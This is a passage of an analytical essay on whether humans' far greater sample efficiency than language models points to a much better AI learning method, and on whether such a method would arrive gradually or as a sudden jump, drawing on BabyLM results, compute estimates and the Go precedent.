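The critics' best reply to the argument from competition is that people learn from far less data than language models do. A 12-year-old speaks fluently after hearing roughly 100 million words, while developers train leading language models on tens of trillions of tokens. If people reach comparable general ability from so much less data, a far better way to learn must be possible, even if researchers haven't found it. But the size of the brain's advantage is disputed, and the advantage may not come from architecture.

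### The gap in data

The essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* traces the figure for children to recordings of the speech around them. The recordings suggest that children hear a few million words a year, or tens of millions by the age of 12, which the organisers of the BabyLM competition round up to 100 million. Among open models, the essay lists DeepSeek-V3 as trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, Qwen 3 on 36 trillion and Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion.

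English text has about 1.3 tokens per word, so the child's total is about 130 million tokens. DeepSeek-V3's training text is about 110,000 times as long, and Llama 4 Scout's is about 310,000 times as long.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that people are close to a million times more sample-efficient than leading AI models. He assumes that people hear and see about 2,000 words an hour, or 200 million tokens by adulthood, and that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. By these figures, the ratio is 50,000 for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens and reaches a million only at 200 trillion. He doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years and credits most of the progress to more and better data. He writes that companies pay at least hundreds of experts to produce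 examples and grading rules for each new skill.

### The gap in compute

Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, reviewed the evidence on how much compute the brain uses in 2020. He thought 10^15 operations a second were more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. Estimates based on how neurons work ranged from about 10^13 to 10^17.

The table compares the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4 with these rates multiplied by 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years of life. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5×10^26 FLOP, one of the largest published estimates.

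| Brain's operations per second | Operations in 32 years | Grok 4's training compute relative to the brain's |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 50,000 times |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 500 times |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 5 times |

At the top of the range, the brain's advantage is less than tenfold, the threshold for a large gain. Carlsmith put the chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 operations a second below 10%. If it does take that many, a person would use over 2,000 times as much compute as Grok 4's training did.

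None of these ratios is a compute-equivalent gain, because that measure requires equal performance, and Grok 4 and a 32-year-old are good at different things. The brain also runs on very different hardware. Even if developers understood its method, they might not get the same efficiency if the method runs poorly on graphics chips.

Steven Byrnes expects a much larger saving. He guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to run a human-level AI at human speed, and even to train it from scratch. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* replies that training would probably take at least 1,000 times more compute than that.

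### The cortex and the genome

Byrnes bases his case mainly on the structure of the brain. The cortex, its folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He thinks it starts with random connections and uses more or less the same learning method for vision, language, movement and reasoning. The genome is too small to describe a complicated method, and evolution had little time to change the brain after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet humans used this one design to invent farming, science and rockets, which have no direct connection to life on the African savannah. He concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core and that language models lack it.

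The point about farming and rockets is plausible. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) similarly argues that learning methods transfer to new subjects much better than trained networks do. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the same method can also train a network to master Go.

People aren't born with a trained network, because the genome is too small to encode one. It has about 3 billion base pairs at two bits each, or about 750 megabytes. The brain has at least 100 trillion synapses (connections between neurons), or roughly 17,000 for each bit in the genome. Most of what people know must therefore come from experience.

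But the genome's 750 megabytes could describe a complicated learner. The code that defines and trains a transformer can fit in 100 kilobytes. If only 1% of the genome described how the brain learns, that description could be 75 times as long as that code. Ryan Greenblatt, who debated this with Byrnes, thinks the brain looks far more complex than a language model. He adds that a 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, yet developing those models took many years of research. So even if Byrnes is right that the brain's method is simple, finding it could take a long time.

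### Is the comparison fair?

Children don't start from nothing, and a 2018 experiment by Rachit Dubey and colleagues shows how much prior knowledge can matter. They disguised objects such as ladders and monsters in a simple video game so that players couldn't easily recognize them. Players took under two minutes to finish the normal game but more than 20 to finish the disguised one, which they explored almost at random. Prior knowledge made people at least ten times faster. The experiment can't show how much of that knowledge was inborn.

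Patel replies that evolution can't have done the equivalent of a model's training, because the genome is too small to store the results. He thinks evolution probably found good settings and goals for learning instead. He adds that an educated person doesn't need 100 teachers to learn another programming language, whereas a model needs a lot of new data for each skill even after its main training run.

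Trained models can learn some things quickly, however, such as an unfamiliar notation, which they can often use after one example in the prompt. O'Neill, in *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, accepts the gap but argues that it measures "the wrong loop", meaning the main training run. This is a good reply for tasks that fit in a prompt. But learning from a prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so the model loses what it learned when the prompt is gone, while people keep what they learn for years.

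#### Sight, sound and touch

Children also learn from their senses, which supply far more data than words do. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* estimates that a child's eyes send about 2.4×10^15 bits to the brain in 12 years. A corpus of 40 trillion tokens contains about 1.6×10^14 bits, so by this count the child gets about 15 times as much data as a model trained on that corpus.

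The essayist Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, objects that raw sensory data is extremely repetitive. Someone who looks at a screen for an hour receives a vast number of bits but learns little from most of them. Gwern and Patel both add that people who are blind or deaf have normal general intelligence. Byrnes makes the same argument about people who are both blind and deaf, and estimates from memory that sight and hearing supply over 99.5% of sensory data.

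If so, a child without either sense would still receive up to 1.2×10^13 bits in 12 years, about a thirteenth of the information in the text corpus. That gap is far smaller than 100,000-fold, but most of those bits would be about touch and movement and would teach the child little about law or chemistry. Counting bits therefore can't settle how much of the larger gap the senses explain.

#### Wider knowledge

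A language model learns far more facts than any person knows, which accounts for some of its extra training text. Gwern also points out that even a small model such as GPT-2 predicts the next token better than people do. People never match a leading model at this, however much they read, so nobody can calculate the brain's compute-equivalent gain from loss. A commenter on Patel's essay made a similar objection.

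The brain's advantage must therefore be in other abilities, such as learning a job from a few examples. Models' wider knowledge doesn't explain why they need so much data to acquire these abilities.

#### Size

Larger models learn more from each token, and the brain may have 10 to 30 times as many synapses as the largest models have parameters. But Patel uses the scaling law with separate terms for size (A/N^α) and data (B/D^β) to argue that size can't explain the gap in learning efficiency.

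When a developer divides a compute budget optimally between parameters (N) and tokens (D), the size term equals β/α times the data term. In an infinitely large model, the size term disappears. The data term can then grow by a factor of 1 + β/α before the loss returns to its old value, so the amount of text can fall by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

This is about 8.5 with the values Hoffmann and colleagues published, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. A later correction of their fit gives about 7. Patel rounds the answer to 10.

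The limit is higher for models trained on more text than is optimal for their size. For 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens, the two fits give a saving of 100 to 350 times. Even that would leave a gap of about 800 times or more. Nobody has tested the formula on models near this size.

### Models with a child's amount of text

The BabyLM competition makes the comparison fairer by limiting the training text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current rules. Entrants may train on at most 100 million words in the Strict track and 10 million in Strict-Small. They may go through the text about ten times, with no other limit on compute. A new track combines English, Dutch and Chinese.

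The final 2026 results aren't out yet because the workshop is in late October. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English score in the multilingual track was 80.75% as of 6 May. The test, BLiMP, pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one and checks whether the model assigns the grammatical one a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. In the original BLiMP study, people also chose between the sentences, and the majority picked the right one in 96.4% of pairs.

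Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that changes to architecture or training methods worked best in the 2025 competition. One winner was a mixture-of-experts model. Another was a diffusion model, which learns to restore text with many words missing. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) describes a third winner, which changed which words were hidden during training. Many entrants ordered the training text from easy to hard, but this was less effective.

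The BabyLM competition suggests that much of the gap in learning efficiency isn't real for grammar. Wilcox et al. (2025) conclude from the first competition that models can learn robust rules of language from a human-sized amount of text, though not in the way a child does. Some of the competition's models beat leading large language models on grammar tests.

The models are much worse at learning from examples in a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues hoped to test them with such prompts, but found that the ability did not develop reliably with so little text. They cite earlier work in which the necessary circuits formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, about 20 to 40 times a child's total.

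BabyLM also gives a limited test of whether pictures and feedback explain the gap. No entry trained on captioned images beat the organisers' baselines, and no entry that learned from a teacher model beat the best ordinary entries, so Choshen and colleagues dropped both as separate tracks. These results suggest that current methods can't easily use such input. But few teams entered, and captioned images are a poor substitute for what a child experiences.

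These models also use much less compute than a child. One of the 2025 baselines had about 120 million parameters and processed 1.6 billion tokens, counting repeats, which takes about 1.2×10^18 FLOP. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, it does about 300,000 times as much in 12 years. Even at 10^13, it does over 3,000 times as much. BabyLM therefore shows what small models can learn from a child's amount of text, but not what a model could learn if it also had a child's amount of compute.

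### Little text and plenty of compute

Other researchers have tested how far extra compute can replace data. In 2025, Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford trained models on only 200 million tokens, not much more than a child hears. Using larger models and repeating the data helped at first, then led to overfitting. They fixed this by making weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, about 30 times stronger than usual. Averaging the predictions of several models helped further. They estimated that with unlimited compute, the full method would need 5.17 times less data to match the standard approach. A single smaller model, trained to imitate the group, kept 83% of the benefit from averaging.

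*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes two other methods. Yang and colleagues (2025) found pairs of related documents in a corpus, trained a model to write one from the other, and added its output to the training text. The improvement was up to about 60% of what 20 times as much original text would have given. Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on patterns from simple grid simulations, which contain no language. The model then learned from real text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster.

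| Method | Approximate saving in text |
|---|---|
| Going through the same text four times | Up to 4 times |
| Strong weight decay and averaged models | 5.2 times |
| Rewriting related documents | 6 times, if the benefit grows with the logarithm of the amount of text |
| Training on grid simulations first | Up to 1.6 times |

If all four savings multiplied in full, they would shrink the gap by a factor of about 200, to roughly 550 to 1,550 times. They probably overlap, as improvements to the transformer did in the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues. A single saving of five or six times leaves a gap of about 20,000 times or more. None of the four methods is a new architecture, and all except the grid simulations need more compute for each token of original text.

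### Architecture or something else?

The brain differs from a transformer in many ways, and nobody knows which of them matter. One difference is that the brain almost certainly doesn't learn by backpropagation. But Gwern notes that every learning rule researchers have proposed in its place performs no better, and often worse. He quotes Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that GPT-4 may have a much better learning algorithm than people do. The failure of these alternatives is only weak evidence about the brain, since researchers may not have tried the rule it uses.

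Children can also choose what to learn, by exploring or asking questions, and in theory this could explain the whole gap. Gwern doubts it, because children explore almost at random and may watch the same video hundreds of times. That is a fair objection to the idea that children choose their data very efficiently, but nobody has measured how much choosing data moderately well improves learning efficiency.

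Planning and mental rehearsal may matter more. The program EfficientZero V2 learns a model of a video game and uses it to predict the results of possible moves. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, its median score was 1.29 times the human baseline. People still beat every program in the comparison on nine of the games, many of which require long exploration before any reward.

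Byrnes objects that results like these leave out much of the practice. If a program played 100 real games and 40 million imagined ones, he would count both when comparing it with a person. He also argues that no existing method could learn to drive in 30 hours, even after the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds. In reply, *Dissolving* gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Nobody has tried this, and two years of driving is still hundreds of times more than 30 hours.

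Gwern's own explanation is mainly about the training recipe. He suggests that the brain is an enormous network that learns from a small, varied set of data through very large changes to its weights. He proposes testing this by training models with trillions of parameters for relatively few steps. If he is right, the brain would be evidence that a new training recipe could bring a large gain, perhaps with an existing architecture.

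### Possible but hard to find

The brain shows that it is physically possible to learn human abilities from the amount of experience a human gets. This makes a failed search less convincing as evidence that no better method exists. Someone certain that a better method exists should not change their mind, however many searches fail. Someone who starts at 90% and thinks the search had a 90% chance of finding such a method should lower their estimate only to 47% after it fails, compared with 9% if they had started at 50%. But the high starting estimate should apply to the claim that some better way of learning exists, which is much broader than the claim that a better architecture exists for today's chips.

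The brain's existence doesn't make its method easy to discover. People watched birds for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane. Nathan, a commenter on Patel's essay, made this objection, saying that matching the brain's efficiency might take $100 trillion of research on chips and AI methods. Patel replied about the consequences, arguing that if models are this useful without human-like learning, models with it would be far more powerful.

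Patel says that AI companies plan to automate AI research first and leave the problem of sample efficiency to the automated researchers. Forethought thinks this could work, since researchers could develop a better learning method inside a data centre and then apply it elsewhere.

The record so far suggests that working out how the brain learns is hard. Byrnes acknowledges that people have spent decades and billions of dollars on it. They have produced dozens of conflicting theories about the layers of the cortex, and the simulations based on those theories are still toy models.

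## Would a much better architecture arrive as a sudden jump?

The brain is evidence that a much better way to learn may exist, but it could still arrive gradually. Suppose a new design starts with a compute-equivalent gain of 0.1. Each year, the established design becomes twice as efficient and the new one four times as efficient, so the new design's gain doubles. It reaches 1 after a little over three years and 10 after a little under seven. Developers who always use the better design never see a jump. Their progress speeds up from twofold to fourfold a year when the new design takes the lead, and anyone who had measured both designs could have predicted roughly when that would happen.

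Sceptics can therefore accept that large gains remain and still doubt that one will appear suddenly. This position is stronger than the claim that researchers have already found the easy gains, because it doesn't depend on how thoroughly they have searched.

### Weak first versions

Christiano made this argument in reply to a commenter who thought that the first version of a new idea is often only slightly better than existing technology. Christiano thought the first version is usually worse and takes work to catch up. In a small field, he argued, everyone ignores a new idea until it overtakes existing technology. In a large field, people usually invest heavily well before that, as he thought they had with solar power, digital computers and deep learning. He allowed that a private project might put in 20 person-years before announcing anything. Outsiders would see a jump, but he expected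 such surprises to become smaller relative to the field as it grew.

Greenblatt made a similar argument to Byrnes in 2025. He added that developers could combine a weak early version of a new method with language models, so its benefits would partly blend into existing trends. He also expected any new method to become useful first with an enormous amount of computing power. He thought that more than a year before anyone could train a superhuman AI on a gaming graphics card, someone would use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

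Linear attention has followed this pattern. The Performer, an early version, needed far more compute than a transformer, while Moonshot's 2025 hybrid reportedly needed slightly less. The improvement took years, happened mostly in public, and reached large models in combination with ordinary attention.

The transformer fits Christiano's view less well. Its early versions failed to beat the LSTM, which he would expect, but one team worked through that stage internally, and most outsiders first saw the finished system.

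### Byrnes's answer

Byrnes agrees that early versions will be weak, but he doubts that many people will notice them. Language models can already do so much that a new method will get little attention or money until it does something they can't. He thinks the method will be nearly complete by then. He guesses that only 0 to 30 person-years of research will separate the first impressive results from superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. A team of 15 could do 30 person-years of work in two years. Byrnes contrasts this with the forecast *AI 2027*, which he reads as estimating that the same progress will take millions of person-years.

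Byrnes's reason is that the two kinds of AI learn differently. Language models imitate human text, which makes them useful early but gives them no clear way to go far beyond what people know. He expects a brain-like AI to work out its understanding from scratch. If it can reach human level that way, he thinks it can keep improving with little extra research. The transition would be gradual only if some obstacle let the AI do impressive work but still kept it from superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of research, and he can't think of one.

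Greenblatt suggested that compute could be the obstacle, because the first useful version might need 1,000 times as much as a human brain uses in a lifetime. Ordinary progress, at the rates given earlier of 2.1-fold to tenfold a year, would close that gap in three to nine years, though a young method might improve faster. Byrnes also expects neuroscience to help, because once researchers understand the outline of how the brain learns, about 100,000 existing papers could supply the details. Greenblatt thinks this is possible but unlikely.

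They also disagree about whether a new method could learn by imitation. Byrnes imagines a device in Alice's brain that makes her repeat whatever she has heard Bob say in the same situation. He thinks the device would hinder her understanding, and that adding imitation to a brain-like AI would likewise make it worse. Greenblatt replied that developers only need some way to use human data, even if the brain's own method makes no use of it. If he is right, a weak version of the new method could be useful early. The hybrids that companies have built so far support him on architecture, but they are weaker evidence about a new way of learning because they all still learn by predicting text.

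### Could one part supply most of the value?

A commenter on the exchange supported Greenblatt with an argument from evolution. Evolution works through small local improvements, so the brain's learning method must consist of many innovations that were each useful on their own, unless it is simple enough to have appeared in about one step. Researchers who rediscover those innovations should then benefit along the way.

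The same commenter conceded that one innovation could still supply most of the value. If nine parts each give a 1.2-fold gain, together they give a gain of about fivefold. Adding a tenth part with a 20-fold gain would make the total jump to about 100-fold.

Another commenter objected that researchers may not find the parts in the order they evolved. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of simpler machines that worked, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. This is a good objection where researchers try to copy the brain, but most architecture researchers modify models that already work, much as those engineers improved working machines.

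Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about a similar case. Yudkowsky pointed out that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's design but less than 10% of humanity's impact on the world. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting for that kind of impact, so it could change abruptly. He expected the usefulness of AI to rise more steadily because developers work on it directly. This answer is convincing for training efficiency, because developers measure loss in every run, but less convincing for an ability that nobody tests.

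Yudkowsky also suggested that an AI system might start working only when someone tells its developers about a missing technique, such as batch normalization. Christiano agreed that this happens all the time in individual projects, but he didn't expect it at the leading edge, where developers have already found the easy improvements.

In reply to the argument from evolution, Byrnes said that useful early versions could exist but precede superintelligence by only 0 to 30 person-years. The commenter then asked why most of the work should come before the first impressive result, rather than a lot before and a lot after. Byrnes's case that most of it comes before depends on his belief that intelligence has a simple core, and the brain's history can't confirm that belief.

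### Go as a test

Both sides appeal to the board game Go, where programs went from very weak to far better than any person. Overall, progress was slow. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports that programs passed human beginners by 1987 and the best players in 2017, so crossing the human range took more than 30 years. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) reports an average gain of 84 Elo points a year since the 1970s. A player with a 200-point Elo lead should win about 76% of games.

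The last part of the climb was much faster. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) gives these ratings:

| Player | Approximate Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo's neural network, without search | 2,200 |
| AlphaGo Zero's neural network, without search | 3,055 |
| Top professionals | 3,600–3,800 |
| AlphaGo Zero, with search | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself, was therefore about 1,400 Elo points above the best human players. That is more than 16 years of progress at the average rate, although Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed that Elo ratings become unreliable so far above the human level. *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that AlphaGo Zero overtook the original AlphaGo after 36 hours of training, while the version that played the champion Lee Sedol had trained for several months. AlphaGo Zero also ran on 4 of Google's AI chips,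 while the version that played Lee used 48.

These results support Byrnes's claim that a finished method can pass quickly from skilled to superhuman play. But AlphaGo combined new and old methods. Neither program's network could match top professionals without search, which means looking ahead through possible moves. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) traces the main ideas to the 1990s, including learning from self-play (1997) and using neural networks to narrow down the choice of moves (1999). In Go, the combination produced the jump, whereas Greenblatt expects combinations with existing systems to smooth out progress. Yudkowsky similarly argued that AlphaGo's many technical precursors did not form a smooth rise in playing strength.

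#### The effect of investment

Christiano attributed AlphaGo's jump in performance to a large laboratory taking the lead in Go from individual programmers. He thought the jump was worth only a few years of progress, and that a field with heavy investment would have less room for one.

The hardware record gives him some support. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* notes that programs at one event in November 2014 ran on laptops with two processor cores, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors in October 2015. Historically, each tenfold increase in computing power came with a gain of about 246 Elo points. If one core counts as one processor, the 600-fold increase would correspond to about 680 points, or eight years of average progress. The estimate is crude because it ignores AlphaGo's graphics chips and because computing power explains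 only about half of the variation between Go programs.

The leading AI companies can't easily repeat such an increase with transformers, because they already spend billions of dollars on them. They could repeat it with a neglected design that researchers have tested only on a few graphics cards. Yudkowsky thinks new technologies often come from neglected areas like this. He noted that companies were spending billions on better software in general, but no other well-funded team of about 15 people was trying to build a system like AlphaGo. Competition prevents jumps only if enough investment goes to the right designs early on.

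#### How much compute separates skilled from superhuman?

Greenblatt used AlphaGo Zero to estimate how quickly a new method would cross the human range. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, it rose from about 2,400 Elo, roughly the level of the 1,000th-best player, to 4,000. Reaching the higher level took a little under three times as much compute as reaching the lower one. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, he warns that comparing two points in the same run can make progress look faster than it is, partly because performance improves as the learning rate falls late in a run. The final AlphaGo Zero used a bigger network and seems to have needed more compute to reach the same two levels.

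From this run, he estimated that ten times as much compute moves a Go program up by two to four standard deviations on the scale of human players. (In a normal distribution, a player two standard deviations above the median is better than about 98% of players.) He placed a skilled player at 2 standard deviations and strongly superhuman play at 7.5, and concluded that the second takes 30 to 300 times as much compute as the first. For AI in general, he expects ten times as much compute to add only about 1.2 standard deviations. At that rate, going from 2 to 7.5 would take almost 40,000 times as much compute.

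Another estimate in these discussions gives a factor of about 1,000 in network size. It assumes that the best Go player is about ten stones (steps of handicap) stronger than an unusually weak person who has trained hard, and that doubling the network adds about one stone of strength.

Whether a 300-fold increase in compute takes years or days depends on how much compute the new method needs to first reach a skilled level. If that takes the largest training run anyone can afford, and developers can increase their compute fivefold a year, the 300-fold increase takes three and a half years without other improvements. If it takes one gaming card, as Byrnes expects, a company could rent 300 cards almost immediately. They therefore disagree about the speed of the transition largely because they disagree about how efficient the first impressive version will be.

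Later work suggests that first versions are often inefficient. OpenAI estimates that AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero a year later with an eighth of the compute. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) reports that KataGo outperformed the open-source Leela Zero by a factor of about 10. But AlphaGo Zero was already superhuman before either improvement, so the first versions in Go were strong despite being inefficient.

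Byrnes compares language models to the Go programs before AlphaGo, and the new method he expects to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt replied that if this comparison holds, language models would first automate a substantial part of human work, and the new method would then take a year or two and vast computing resources to overtake the best people. He sees this as quite different from a sudden breakthrough by a small group.

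### Early signs of a new method

If Christiano and Greenblatt are right, researchers should be able to detect a much better architecture through measurements before it replaces the transformer. One sign would be a larger scaling exponent. With an exponent of 0.12, for example, ten times as much compute would close 24% of the gap to the loss floor, compared with 19% on the fitted transformer curve. Researchers could see this by training the new design at several sizes, even while it still performed worse than the transformer.

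Another sign would be unusual data efficiency. The BabyLM models, trained on only about as much text as a child encounters, could not reliably learn from examples in a prompt. A small model that could do this with the same amount of training text would be remarkable even if it knew few facts. We should also expect investment to rise early and developers to start adding parts of the new method to ordinary models.

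Byrnes expects much less warning. He thinks that shortly before superintelligence, the method could still be a niche subject with toy demonstrations, a few enthusiasts and perhaps some profitable uses in robotics. He compares it to probabilistic programming, a way of writing statistical models as computer code, which does well on a few benchmarks but gets little attention. Many obscure methods fit this description, so finding one would hardly support his view, and a lack of clear warning signs would not count against it.

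Yudkowsky also thought the standard measurements might miss a new method. When Christiano asked whether scaling curves would look distinctive, Yudkowsky answered that the method might bring no big jump on existing tasks but improve much faster on less popular ones. Christiano thought that even transformers had not made the curves jump much, and that they arrived before people were testing the tasks where transformers help most. Researchers looking for early signs should therefore include tasks that few developers train for, such as learning an unfamiliar skill from a few hours of practice.

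Some outcomes would clearly favour one side. Byrnes would be wrong if language models founded a company and built it up to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help, which he predicts they will never be able to do. Christiano and Greenblatt would be wrong if a small group with a few graphics cards overtook the leading models with a method that had no useful earlier version.
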